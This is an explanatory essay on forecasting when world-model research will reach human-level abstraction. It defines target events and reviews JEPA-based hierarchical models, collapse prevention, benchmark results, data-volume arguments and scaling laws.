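# How Long World-Model Research May Take to Reach Human-Level Abstraction

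## What exactly is being forecast

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from its present state, usually given an action. A world model of a billiard table takes the positions and speeds of the balls and a proposed stroke, and predicts the balls' positions and speeds a moment later. In symbols, it estimates p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. Because its output is also a state, the model can run repeatedly on its own predictions to forecast the whole shot. A player or robot can then compare several strokes before making one.

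*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality in their heads, and to Edward Tolman, whose rats learned a maze and then took shortcuts they had never walked. Many AI researchers now think that machines will match human understanding only when they have world models of comparable quality. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is the best known of them. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun reduces the definition to "state, action, next state". He also allows for models without the action, because an astronomer can predict where a planet will be without being able to move it.

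Useful prediction depends on abstractions, which are representations that drop detail and keep what is needed for some range of predictions. LeCun's example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas to the amount n of it (R is a constant). A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules. The law ignores their individual positions and velocities and still gives the pressure, provided that the molecules rarely bump into each other. It cannot predict where a particular molecule will go, which is why the definition covers only *some range* of predictions.

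LeCun describes all of science as a hierarchy of such abstractions: particles, atoms, molecules, proteins, cells, organs, organisms, societies, ecosystems. Quantum field theory could in principle describe his conversation with Manyika, but someone would have to measure the wave function of everything in the room, so psychology works better in practice. Each level leaves out detail from the one below, and the coarser description allows predictions further ahead.

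A computer needs these representations as numbers. An encoder network turns an input, such as an image, into a vector, and the latent space is the space of these internal vectors. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes latent states as compact, meaning that they capture the structure that matters for a task and discard irrelevant detail. Models are designed to do this but may not succeed. Training determines what each number represents, without anyone specifying it, and much of the disagreement about timescales is about whether training will produce anything like the abstractions that people use.

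### Four lines of work

Researchers apply the term "world model" to very different systems. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition, and *WorldFoundry* (2026) calls the lack of one a fundamental obstacle to progress in generative world modelling. Four lines of work matter for a forecast.

LeCun's own programme focuses on prediction in latent space. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to predict the representation of missing or future input rather than the input itself, so it can leave out what it cannot predict. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) stacks up to four such models into a hierarchical world model in which higher levels predict further ahead in less detail.

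Generative simulators output the predicted future as images or video. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* turns text or a picture into a photorealistic scene that the user can explore and alter. The scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. *World Models* would distinguish simulators of this kind from predictive world models that support decisions, because a program can generate convincing footage without taking any action as input.

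World models may also form inside large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly to predict text and are then trained further on tasks. Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on the moves of Othello games, encodes the full board in its internal activations, and *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that a linear readout recovers the board with over 99% accuracy. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a test for whether a network has a world model. A simple function must be able to recover the state of the world from the network's activations, and no equally simple function may be able to recover it from the raw input, since otherwise the "model" was already in the data. These criteria deliberately cover states and not the effects of actions, so a network could pass and still lack a model of what happens when somebody intervenes.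 *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that standard text training does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions. Training directly on the task helps. In *From Word to World* (2025), LLMs that learned to predict the next state of text-based environments kept a coherent state over long interactions, though their robustness depended on how much behaviour the training data covered.

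The smallest line of work tries to extract a world model that people can read. Thane Ruthenis, in *Research Agenda* (2025), proposes a process that would produce a symbolic structure, closer to a program than to a neural network. His premise is that the universe is "well-abstracting", meaning that the low-level parts of a system are independent of one another given its high-level state. If so, a strong enough compression of enough natural data would have to discover the high-level states, because storing shared information once takes less space than storing it in every part. The process is still only a plan, and Ruthenis describes one of its three subproblems as "basically greenfield".

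### Four target events

"Human-level abstraction" could refer to any rung of LeCun's ladder, from falling objects to institutions, and to any of these lines of work. It has no single date for that reason. A forecast needs a target event, meaning a precisely described achievement whose date the forecaster estimates. Four candidates cover most of what people have in mind:

1. A system drops irrelevant detail by itself in simple environments.
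2. A system gains a toddler's physical common sense from natural video.
3. A system acquires new concepts in unfamiliar settings from about as much experience as a person needs.
4. A system yields a world model that people can read and use on its own.

Event 1 is the easiest to check. The system must learn what to ignore without being told through labels or rewards. Experimenters then freeze its representation and train probes, small networks that each try to read a given quantity from that representation. The system succeeds if the probes can recover the quantities that matter for a task named in advance, but not the others. Any outside laboratory with the code could judge the result.

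Zhang and colleagues ran probes of this kind. In a simulated maze with a four-legged "ant", the higher levels of their hierarchy kept the ant's position and lost much of the detail of its pose. In a world of four rooms, they lost track of a distractor that occasionally jumped to a random place. They showed little of this selective loss in two manipulation tasks, pushing a block and lifting a cube. So event 1 has already occurred if "simple environments" means *some* simple environments, but not if it means all of them. The result also falls short of the event because training makes each level drop what it cannot predict, which is not quite the same as what is irrelevant. If the colour of the maze walls changed between episodes but stayed fixed within each, it would be predictable but useless to the ant, and the prediction objective alone would not train the higher levels to drop it.

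Event 2 is measured against what infants learn. LeCun says babies learn about gravity at around eight months, since most six-month-olds have not grasped that every unsupported object falls, but ten-month-olds have. Between those ages, they throw toys off highchairs and watch them fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't. A similar test for a system would show it possible and impossible events and check whether its prediction error jumps at the impossible ones. The system would succeed if, after training on ordinary footage without captions, it matched toddlers on the same unpublished clips, covering concepts such as support, collision and hidden objects. Developmental psychologists would be the natural judges, since they know how to test the children.

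Event 2 does not specify how much video may be used. Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports LeCun's figure of about 16,000 waking hours for a four-year-old. A company could satisfy event 2 with far more footage than that, which would show that video suffices but not that a machine learns as efficiently as a child.

Event 3 concerns how efficiently the system learns. The system enters environments whose rules appear nowhere in its training data, and it gets no more trials than people who are new to them. It must then solve a new problem that requires the concept and can't be solved with memorised moves. The organisation judging this would design the environments, keep them secret and pay people to set the baseline. The comparison should count only experience in the new environments, because adult newcomers also bring decades of earlier learning.

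The concepts also need a size limit. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Brodsky that humanity took tens of thousands of years to get from retinal images to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. No one person's experience would have been enough. Event 3 makes sense for concepts that an individual can learn in, say, an afternoon, and a forecaster who means the invention of new physics should name that as a separate event.

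Event 4 tests what readers can do with the world model, rather than what the machine can do. Ruthenis asks for a model that is "sufficiently powerful", "safe", "easily interpretable" and "well-structured". He uses "easily interpretable" to mean that reading the model should resemble understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, and "well-structured" to mean that a reader can find specific information quickly. A workable criterion is therefore that specialists who did not help build the model can find the relevant piece, understand it, and use it to make correct predictions without running the system that produced it. The same specialists judge whether the criterion is met. Ruthenis wants a much more powerful model than this criterion requires, with knowledge on the order of a recipe for mind uploading. A readable model of a chemical plant would satisfy event 4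 but fall far short of that.

These events could happen out of order. Ruthenis hopes to reach event 4 directly. LeCun is content with models that predict accurately, even if they explain nothing, so his programme could succeed by his own standards without event 4 ever happening.

### Predictor, simulator and self-revising model

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, offers a different way to mark progress, with three levels of capability. A predictor gets single steps right. A simulator chains those steps into long forecasts, which must stay usable over the whole horizon, change sensibly when the action changes, and obey the laws of the domain. A self-revising model, or "Evolver", also traces a failed prediction to a cause, makes a lasting change to itself, and tests that change before relying on it.

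Event 2 roughly matches the simulator level for the physical world, and event 3 is closest to the self-revising level, but the match is loose. The self-revising level sets no limit on how much experience the repair may consume, so a system could reach it and fail event 3. A system could also meet event 3 without reaching the level. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), a language model is given a string of fruit names produced by a random walk over a hidden graph and must infer the graph. Anything it learns this way lasts only as long as the prompt. A far more capable system of this sort might meet event 3, but it would not count as self-revising because Chu and colleagues explicitly exclude fixes that exist only in the context. Events 1 and 4 have no corresponding level, because the levels grade what a model can do and not how it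 represents things. However, Chu and colleagues argue separately that genuine revision of governing laws will require a symbolic representation. If they are right, the most ambitious form of event 3 will also involve something like event 4.

The scheme's second axis, which separates physical, digital, social and scientific worlds, may be more useful to a forecaster than the first, because success is much harder to judge in some of these worlds than in others. A physics engine can check a prediction about colliding blocks, and running a program shows what it does. Testing a scientific prediction generally requires experiments. In the social world, people's beliefs about a situation change the situation, as when a rumour that a bank is failing causes it to fail. It will therefore be harder to certify a system as "human-level" on the upper rungs of the ladder than on the lower ones, whatever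 the system can do.

A forecast such as "L3 by 2030" should name the scheme it uses, because it could mean two different things. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) also uses the labels L1 to L3, but for how deeply a world model affects the agent that uses it. At L1 the model guides the agent's decisions, at L2 it reshapes the agent's policy through training, and at L3 the model and the agent improve together.

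### Which systems count

A forecaster must also decide whether any system counts, or only one trained mainly on sensory data such as video, touch and sound. LeCun holds that training on text alone will never reach human level. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) similarly requires a world model to handle all perceptual modalities, so its definition excludes text-only LLMs. *From Tokens to States*, by contrast, treats LLMs as a special case of world models. Angjoo Kanazawa, a Berkeley computer scientist, said in Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* that in a way the LLM "already has a very good world model", though nobody quite understands how it works.

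Forecasters don't have to resolve this dispute, but they do have to specify which question they are answering. They can forecast when a capability will exist in "any system", or when a particular research programme will deliver it in a "mainly sensory" one. Event 2 is worded for the second question, and removing "from natural video" gives the open version. The restricted date cannot come before the open one, because every system that meets the restricted condition also meets the open one.

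Systems that combine sensory and language models are hard to classify. Genie 4 generates sights and sounds, but The Indian Express reports that it relies on Google's Gemini models to keep a scene coherent, with a language model acting as a kind of director. Whether it counts as "mainly sensory" depends on whether one considers only the simulator or the whole system. Forecasters who use this restriction should specify which they mean and how much text would rule a system out.

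### One set of beliefs, two dates

Suppose Ana and Ben agree about everything. For each event, they give the same median date, the year by which they think it has a 50% chance of having happened. The years below are made up.

| Target event | Any system | Trained mainly on sensory data |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drops irrelevant detail (all of a fixed set of simple environments) | 2028 | 2028 |
| 2. Toddler's physical common sense | 2030 | 2033 |
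| 3. New concepts from human amounts of experience | 2034 | 2041 |
| 4. Readable, usable world model | 2044 | 2047 |

A journalist asks both of them when AI will reach human-level abstraction. Ana, who works on household robots, takes the question to be about physical common sense, however the machine acquired it, and answers 2030. Ben, who studies how children learn, takes it to be about event 3, would not count a system that got its concepts from text, and answers 2041. The journalist reports that experts are eleven years apart and gives the average, about 2035, which is not the date either forecaster gives for anything in the table.

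## How present methods learn abstractions

A JEPA trains its encoder together with a second network, the predictor. The predictor takes the encoder's vector for the present video frame, and usually an action, and estimates the vector for the next frame. The encoder then processes the real next frame, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared distance between the estimate and the real vector:

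prediction error = ‖F(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

Here zₜ is the encoder's vector for the frame at time t, aₜ is the action and F is the predictor. Training needs no labels or rewards.

By itself, this objective has a useless solution. Suppose the video shows a falling ball and the encoder outputs one number per frame. A good encoder might output the ball's height, which is 3.0 now and 2.4 a moment later. If the predictor estimates 2.5, the squared error is 0.01. An encoder that outputs 7 for every frame gets a lower error of zero, because the predictor can always predict 7. This is collapse, a training failure in which the representation drops the information that matters because that makes prediction easy. In a milder form, the encoder divides all the heights by ten, which makes the error a hundred times smaller without adding any information about the ball.

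### How SIGReg prevents collapse

Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced a remedy called SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation) in 2025, as part of their LeJEPA method. SIGReg penalises vectors in a training batch for departing from a standard Gaussian distribution, which is a round cloud centred on zero with the same spread in every direction. Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg picks random directions, projects all the vectors onto each one, and compares each projection with a bell curve. H-JEPA uses 1,024 directions. SIGReg relies on a theorem by Cramér and Wold, which implies that a cloud must be Gaussian if its projection is a bell curve in every direction.

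The encoder that always outputs 7 now incurs a large penalty, because its projections are spikes. Shrinking all the outputs is also penalized, because it makes the bell curves too narrow. SIGReg penalizes redundancy as well. If two coordinates both encode the ball's height, each can have the right distribution on its own, but the projection onto one diagonal between them has twice the right variance and the projection onto the other has none. The encoder therefore has to put different information into different coordinates.

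The full loss is the prediction error plus the SIGReg penalty multiplied by a weight, λ. Abstraction comes from minimizing both terms together. SIGReg makes the vectors vary, while the prediction error rises with any variation that the predictor gets wrong. The easiest way to keep both low is to represent things that differ across the data but are predictable from one moment to the next. From videos of windy streets, the network therefore learns to represent the layout of the buildings rather than the fluttering of the leaves, without labels marking the leaves as unimportant.

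LeWorldModel (LeWM), which Lucas Maes and colleagues published in March 2026, applies this recipe to control. It learns from recorded frames and actions. To act, it encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted outcome is close to that goal in latent space. In *Two Actions from One State* (2026), a follow-up that reuses LeWM's planner, the search tries 300 action sequences in the model, keeps the 30 best, samples new ones around them and repeats, up to 30 times in one task. The goals are only 25 steps ahead. Another follow-up, *JEPA-Shield* (2026), adds a separate decoder to recognise unsafe regions, because LeWM's training objective contains no direct information about physical positions or safety.

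### What the theory guarantees

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that a predictable representation cannot scramble the true structure of a certain idealised world, though it could do so in general.

The modeled world has N hidden variables, such as positions and angles. An unknown process, such as a camera, turns these variables into observations and may mix them in a very complicated way. The learner sees pairs of observations from nearby moments and must map the two observations in each pair to similar vectors, while keeping the overall distribution of vectors Gaussian. This is LeJEPA's objective, which has no actions or predictor.

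The main theorem assumes that the hidden variables are independent of one another, that each has a Gaussian distribution which stays the same over time, and that each changes according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how closely the next value resembles the present one. Under these assumptions, the loss reaches its minimum only when the learned representation is a rotation of the true hidden variables, possibly with a reflection. In other words, a perfectly trained encoder has undone the camera.

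The proof works because distorting a Gaussian variable makes it less predictable. If ρ = 0.9, a feature proportional to a hidden variable has a correlation of 0.9 between the two moments, while a purely quadratic feature has 0.9² = 0.81 and a purely cubic one has 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Every feature is a mixture of such parts, so any nonlinear part lowers the correlation and raises the loss. Klindt and colleagues also show that small shortfalls in training cause only small errors in the representation. If the planning objective doesn't change under rotation, as with the distance to a goal, planning in the latent space gives the same plan as planning with the true variables.

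These results are strong, but they require the Gaussian assumption. Klindt and colleagues prove that, among worlds with independent variables, stationary distributions and additive noise, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian ones. They argue that variables which matter for tasks are often sums of many small influences and so tend to be Gaussian, but they call this an argument rather than evidence. They also tested the method on a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process, a linear function of the true angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the representation. On recordings of a controller reaching for targets, it never explained more than 50%, although in the best case a linear readout could still recover each angle fairly well (R² of about 0.8). Those recordings broke several assumptions at once, so we can't tell from this test which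 one mattered most. But most footage of people and robots also shows them pursuing goals, so it may break the same assumptions.

A more basic limitation for forecasting abstraction is that the theorem assumes the representation has exactly as many coordinates as the world has hidden variables, so the encoder never has to drop anything. When Klindt and colleagues gave an encoder fewer coordinates, it kept some variables nearly intact and lost the others, and they leave open which ones it keeps. The theorem therefore addresses faithfulness but not how to choose what to leave out, which abstraction also requires. Klindt and colleagues also leave the effects of actions to future work. *Two Actions from One State* studies these effects experimentally by checking whether a linear readout of the model's predicted changes matches the physical changes that an action causes.

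### How H-JEPA stacks its models

LeWM predicts in short steps, which makes distant goals harder to reach because errors accumulate from one step to the next and the planner has to choose a long sequence of actions all at once. H-JEPA, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, adds models on top of LeWM that predict in longer steps.

The stride is the number of lower-level steps that make up one step at the level above. In the simulated environments, a level-1 step covers five simulator time steps and every stride is two, so steps at levels 2, 3 and 4 cover 10, 20 and 40 time steps.

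Each level also has its own latent space and predictor. At each level above the first, an encoder turns a vector from the level below into a new one, and another network condenses two lower-level actions into a "macro-action" of four numbers.

Each level uses the loss described above, with the prediction error and the SIGReg penalty computed in that level's own latent space. Training minimises the sum over all levels at once. Higher levels predict over longer steps, which encourages them to drop detail. In one representative recording of the simulated ant, its pose varied on a timescale of about 20 simulator steps and its position on a timescale of about 175. Level 3 predicts 20 steps ahead. By then the legs could be almost anywhere in their cycle, while the ant itself has hardly moved, so position is much easier to represent than pose.

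Planning runs from the top down. With three levels in the ant's maze, it goes as follows:

1. The encoders turn the current view and the goal picture into vectors at every level.
2. Level 3 searches for five macro-actions whose predicted result is as close as possible to the goal. These cover 100 simulator steps. The state it predicts after the first macro-action becomes the subgoal for level 2.
3. Level 2 searches for two macro-actions that reach this subgoal. It passes its own prediction through the level-3 encoder before comparing, so it has to match only what level 3 represents. If level 3 represents "at the next corner" and not the pose of the legs, any pose at the corner will do.
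4. Level 1 does the same with level 2's first predicted state, and outputs the torques for the ant's joints over the next ten steps.
5. The ant carries out those ten steps, and the whole process starts again.

The three levels search over only 20, 8 and 80 numbers. The flat planner has to choose 920 numbers together, because it looks 115 simulator steps ahead and the ant takes eight torques per step.

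### What the hierarchy gains

Zhang and colleagues tested H-JEPA in four simulated environments, with an ant maze (Visual AntMaze), four rooms with a moving distractor (FourRoom), a T-shaped block to push (Push-T) and a cube to pick up (Cube). They ran 50 tasks in each environment with each of three separately trained models. In November, Li, Zhou and colleagues (*WARP-JEPA*, 2026) retrained the hierarchical models with the official settings. The table gives the percentage of tasks that succeeded, with Zhang and colleagues' figures before the slash and Li and colleagues' after it.

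| Environment | Flat (LeWM) | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual AntMaze | 18 | 39 / 45 | 73 / 59 | 63 / 62 |
| FourRoom | 41 | 81 / 83 | 96 / 92 | 80 / 91 |
| Cube | 32 | 47 / 48 | 60 | 55 |
| Push-T | 40 | 45 / 41 | 17 / 15 | 1 / 0 |

The best-known result is the rise on AntMaze from 18% with a flat model to 73%. The second group got 59% at three levels, which is further from 73% than the variation between training runs would suggest. They didn't retrain the flat model, so the 18% has no independent check. The drop from three levels to four on AntMaze is weak evidence that four levels are too many, because it was small compared with the variation between runs and did not recur in the second group's models. The Cube figures for three and four levels also need care, because Cube tasks are so short that the planner skips the levels above the second. Li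 and colleagues left those versions out for this reason.

Unlike the flat model, H-JEPA both divides the task in time and represents goals more abstractly. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues compared it with HWM, a hierarchy they built from the same code and data. HWM's upper levels use the level-1 vectors unchanged, so all its levels share one latent space. HWM beat the flat model in all four environments, so dividing the task in time helps by itself. Separate latent spaces made a large difference only on AntMaze, where H-JEPA with three levels succeeded nearly twice as often as HWM. H-JEPA's advantage was smaller on Cube, and the two did about equally well on FourRoom and Push-T.

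In a further AntMaze experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the flat planner and the level-1 predictions, and changed only the latent space in which the planner measured its distance from the goal. In the level-1 space, the distance hardly changes until the ant is almost at the goal, so it gives the planner little indication of progress. In the higher-level spaces, the distance falls steadily as the ant moves along the corridors. Using these spaces to measure distance raised success to 31% at best, compared with 18% for LeWM, so most of the rise to 73% also required the subgoals.

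Since November, it has been less clear how much the depth of the hierarchy helps. Li and colleagues froze their retrained models and replaced the planner with one that learns to propose good plans. On AntMaze, success rose to about 79% with two levels, 81% with three and between 83% and 89% with four. The gap between two levels and three shrank from 14 points with the original planner to about 2, so much of the third level's benefit seems to have come from making the search easier. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the new planner also learned by imitating recorded behaviour, and nobody has tried it on the flat model.

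In the Push-T experiments, the model predicted that the original planner's plans would end at a distance of 17 from the goal, compared with 215 for the expert's actions, yet the planner succeeded in only 42% of the tasks. A planner that searches hard enough will find actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly. A success rate therefore measures the model and the planner together, so a forecaster interested in abstraction learns more from probes of the representation.

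### Where selective abstraction does not appear

Those probes showed little selective loss of detail in Push-T and Cube. Zhang and colleagues relate this to how differently the parts of a scene move. For each dataset, they computed a typical frequency for each component, such as the agent's position or the pose of its body, and divided the highest by the lowest. The ratio was between 3.1 and 12.7 for AntMaze, FourRoom and a simulated humanoid, and the higher levels lost fast detail in all three. It was between 1.2 and 1.6 for Push-T, Cube and a collection of real robot videos, where the higher levels lost little fast detail.

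Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at a twofold difference, but no dataset fell between 1.6 and 3.1, so the real threshold could be anywhere in that range. Six datasets are also too few to establish that frequency is the cause. The loss depends on predictability, and frequency is only a rough guide to it, since a fast-swinging pendulum is easy to predict.

Even so, the pattern makes sense. When a robot pushes a block, the arm and the block move at about the same pace, so predicting further ahead doesn't lead the model to keep one and drop the other. People easily form abstractions here, such as "stuck in the corner" or "almost in place", that don't consist of the slow parts of the scene. Researchers disagree about whether the recipe can be extended to such concepts.

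The upper levels also depend on what the recordings show. When Zhang and colleagues trained AntMaze models only on random exploration, the two-level model succeeded 11% of the time and a flat model 18%. Their best two-level result in this experiment was 67%, when level 1 learned from exploration and level 2 from ants walking towards goals. Swapping the two datasets reduced success to 2%. These results fit poorly with the theory, because Klindt and colleagues recommend data that resemble a random walk. Such data seem to suit the lower level, but the upper level needs examples of purposeful behaviour.

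Deeper hierarchies fail most clearly on Push-T. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is a shortage of usable data. Each training sample must come from a single recording, and deeper hierarchies need longer samples, at least 61 simulator steps for three levels and 121 for four. Push-T recordings average only 125 steps. The three-level model therefore trained on 58% as many samples as LeWM, and the four-level model on 14%. Li and colleagues offer a different explanation for the four-level failure. One top-level step covers 40 simulator steps, half an episode, and the pusher can touch and leave the block several times in that period.

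The cost experiment gives some evidence about which explanation is right. When Zhang and colleagues planned using only the four-level model's bottom level, which takes short steps, they succeeded in just 1% of tasks. Overlong steps at the top can't be the direct cause of that, so a shortage of training is more plausible. In the three-level model, the bottom level alone succeeded in 31% of tasks, compared with 17% for the full hierarchy. The upper levels made planning worse there, and either explanation could explain why. Nobody has yet tested the explanations by training on longer Push-T recordings.

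### Real video and the inverse-dynamics loss

The most serious failure appeared on DROID, a collection of about 75,000 recordings of people operating real robot arms by remote control. The room, the lighting and the objects change from one recording to the next. When the model was trained with only prediction error and SIGReg, it encoded the background but not the robot.

This is the same problem as the maze whose walls change colour between episodes. An encoder could assign each room a random vector drawn from a Gaussian distribution and output that vector for every frame filmed there. Across the whole collection, the vectors would form a perfect Gaussian, so SIGReg would impose no penalty. Within a recording the vector would never change, so a predictor that copied the previous vector would make no error. The loss would be as low as possible, even though the representation contained no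 information about the arm. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough variety of scenes, no penalty that depends only on the overall distribution of vectors can rule out this solution, because such a penalty never compares the vectors of successive frames. The simulated environments avoided the problem because their backgrounds hardly vary, which leaves the encoder little to represent except the things that move.

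The fix that worked was an inverse-dynamics loss. A small extra network predicts which action the robot took between two successive frames, using only the vectors for those frames. Identical vectors would contain no information about the action, so the encoder has to represent the arm. In one set of runs with a flat model, plans made with this loss scored about 31% on a scale where 0% means never moving the arm and 100% means following the expert's path. Without the loss, the plans were no better than doing nothing. Adding a second level improved on the flat model, and H-JEPA again did better than HWM.

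However, no robot carried out these plans. Zhang and colleagues compared them with the expert's recorded path on 16 selected clips of about seven seconds each. They checked this kind of score on the simulated cube, where they could see whether plans succeeded. No plan below a certain score succeeded, but most of those above it failed too, and in some cases a flat and a hierarchical planner had equal scores but one succeeded at grasping and the other failed. A better score on DROID is therefore evidence that one planner is better than another, but little evidence of how many tasks either would complete. Other JEPAs have gone further with robots. According to *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), V-JEPA 2, a single-level model trained first on video and then on a modest amount of robot data, can handle manipulation tasks without task-specific training.

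The inverse-dynamics loss favours what the agent controls, which is not the same as what matters. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Vlad Sobal and colleagues that used images of three dots, one still, one moved by the agent and one moving at random. A model trained on prediction alone kept the still dot and lost the others. With an inverse-dynamics loss, the model kept the dot that the agent moved and lost the still one. In a kitchen, the still object might be a shelf that a robot arm must not hit.

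The loss also requires a record of the actions, which ordinary video doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues tried a substitute that rewards the representation for changing over time. The substitute stopped the predictor from always predicting no change, but none of the resulting models produced plans that worked clearly better than keeping the arm still.

### Progress towards the target events

H-JEPA partly meets event 1, which is dropping irrelevant detail in simple environments. It does this in the maze and the four rooms but not in the two manipulation environments. On DROID, the model trained without the inverse-dynamics loss also dropped detail by itself, but it dropped relevant detail.

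H-JEPA does not achieve event 2, learning a toddler's physical common sense from natural video. Zhang and colleagues did not test for it, and the inverse-dynamics loss in their method would have to be replaced before it could learn from varied footage without action records. Learning from video first, as V-JEPA 2 does, may get around this.

It is also far from event 3, learning new concepts from human amounts of experience. It learned the ant's maze from 25,000 recordings of 400 steps each and was tested in the same maze.

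H-JEPA is not an attempt at event 4, a world model that people can read. Its states are unlabeled vectors, and Zhang and colleagues had to train further networks to turn them back into pictures to see what the higher levels had kept.

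## Whether more data and computation will be enough

One response to H-JEPA's failures is to keep the method and train larger networks on more data. Such scaling has worked very well for text. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, found little hard evidence that it will stop working soon.

In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says he had worked on video prediction for at least ten years, hoping that a system able to predict what happens next would have to learn that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. He chose video because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything". Contrary to his expectations, predicting the next word in text then worked far better than anything he had tried on video.

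His explanation is that words form a finite list. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 entries gives each entry a probability, and training raises the probability of the word that came next. There are too many possible video frames to list. Even a grey picture of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^4096 possible versions, or about 10^9864. A network could instead output a single best guess. But if a ball may roll left or right, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two frames, which shows a faint ball in both places. Early video predictors produced blurry pictures for this reason.

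LeCun's solution, latent prediction, works if the ball's direction doesn't matter, because the encoder can leave it out. But if a robot has to catch the ball, the direction is important and unpredictable, so a predictor that outputs a single vector has to average the possible directions again.

Diffusion models have since made it possible to predict pixels without writing out the probabilities of all possible frames. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into data a little at a time, and each run produces one plausible video, with the ball going left or right. So LeCun's argument about listing frames doesn't rule out convincing video, but his other objection, that such a model has to use computation on every leaf and shadow, still applies.

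The success of models trained on text shows that a simple training objective can achieve much more than an expert expects. But LeCun expected prediction to work and was wrong about which data it would work on. His mistake is also a reason not to assume that what worked for text will work for video.

### Comparing a child with a language model

LeCun argues that text alone cannot be enough because a small child takes in more data than an LLM. His slides for a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, which share the title *World Models* with the survey mentioned earlier, give the calculation:

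- Child aged four: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes
- LLM: 3 × 10^13 tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10^14 bytes

A token is a word or a piece of one. A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to read that much text.

The two totals are too close for their order to mean much. One byte per second is a round figure, and halving it would make the LLM's total larger. The same slides say that V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, which is over 60 times as many hours as the four-year-old has been awake. V-JEPA 2 still does not understand the world as well as a four-year-old. This weakens the argument, because it means the amount of visual data can't be the only thing that language models lack.

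Bytes are a poor measure because they count everything equally. By LeCun's method, a child who stares at a blank ceiling for an hour receives 7.2 billion bytes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) separates the content of data into the part that an observer with limited computing power cannot predict and the structure that such an observer can learn, called epiplexity. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph leaves the number of bytes unchanged but removes nearly all the structure.

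Researchers can roughly estimate epiplexity, the amount of structure a model has absorbed, from the area between the model's training curve and the curve's final level. A model trained on random digits starts at its final error and stays there, so the area is zero. On a video of a blank wall, the error drops almost at once, so the area is small. A large area means that the model kept finding new structure for a long time. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity helps explain why training on text transfers to other tasks more broadly than training on images. They also warn that it doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for a particular task.

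Text also has an advantage over video because people wrote it using abstractions they had already found. The word "gravity" takes up seven bytes and stands for an abstraction that took centuries to find, whereas video shows only many examples of objects falling. Children have an advantage too, because they can choose much of their own data, as in LeCun's example of babies throwing toys, while a model trained on recorded video can't.

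If images contained general abstractions that text lacks, one might expect training on them to improve performance on language tasks. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares models trained with images to matched models trained with the image content removed. Their average scores on 15 text benchmarks were nearly the same at every model size. The models trained with images did better on coding, general understanding and common sense, but not by enough to change the average much. This is only weak evidence against LeCun's view, because written tests may not measure most of what a child learns by watching.

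### Measured scaling curves

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to the resources used in training. The usual form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, E is a floor that no amount of computation gets below, and α determines how fast the error approaches the floor. Such laws matter to a forecaster because they allow predictions about models that nobody has trained yet.

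The first scaling laws for world models came from video games and other simulations. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024) reports that the best model size grew as C^0.49, where C is training compute, when the researchers divided each image into 256 tokens, and as C^0.62 when they used 540. The exponent depends on how images are divided into tokens, so a value measured with one method can't be applied to another.

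*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion models trained on video from cars in 28 countries. Across models with 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the fitted exponent for computation was α ≈ 0.154, so ten times the computation removes about 30% of the error above the floor. The separate exponents were 0.21 for model size and about 0.74 for the number of clips seen in training, so longer training is the quickest way to improve a given model. However, each model soon approaches its own floor, and only a larger model has a lower one.

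Besnier and colleagues then used the law to predict the error of a model with 9 billion parameters, eight times the size of the largest model used to fit it. The prediction was 0.0753 and the result was 0.0781, a difference of 3.6%. That percentage makes the prediction look more accurate than it was, because most of the error is a floor that the law assumes scaling can't reduce. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had already reached 0.0828 after a similar amount of training, so the law predicted an improvement of 0.0075. The actual improvement was 0.0047, about 60% of that. Besnier and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a lower learning rate, which they needed to keep the large model stable.

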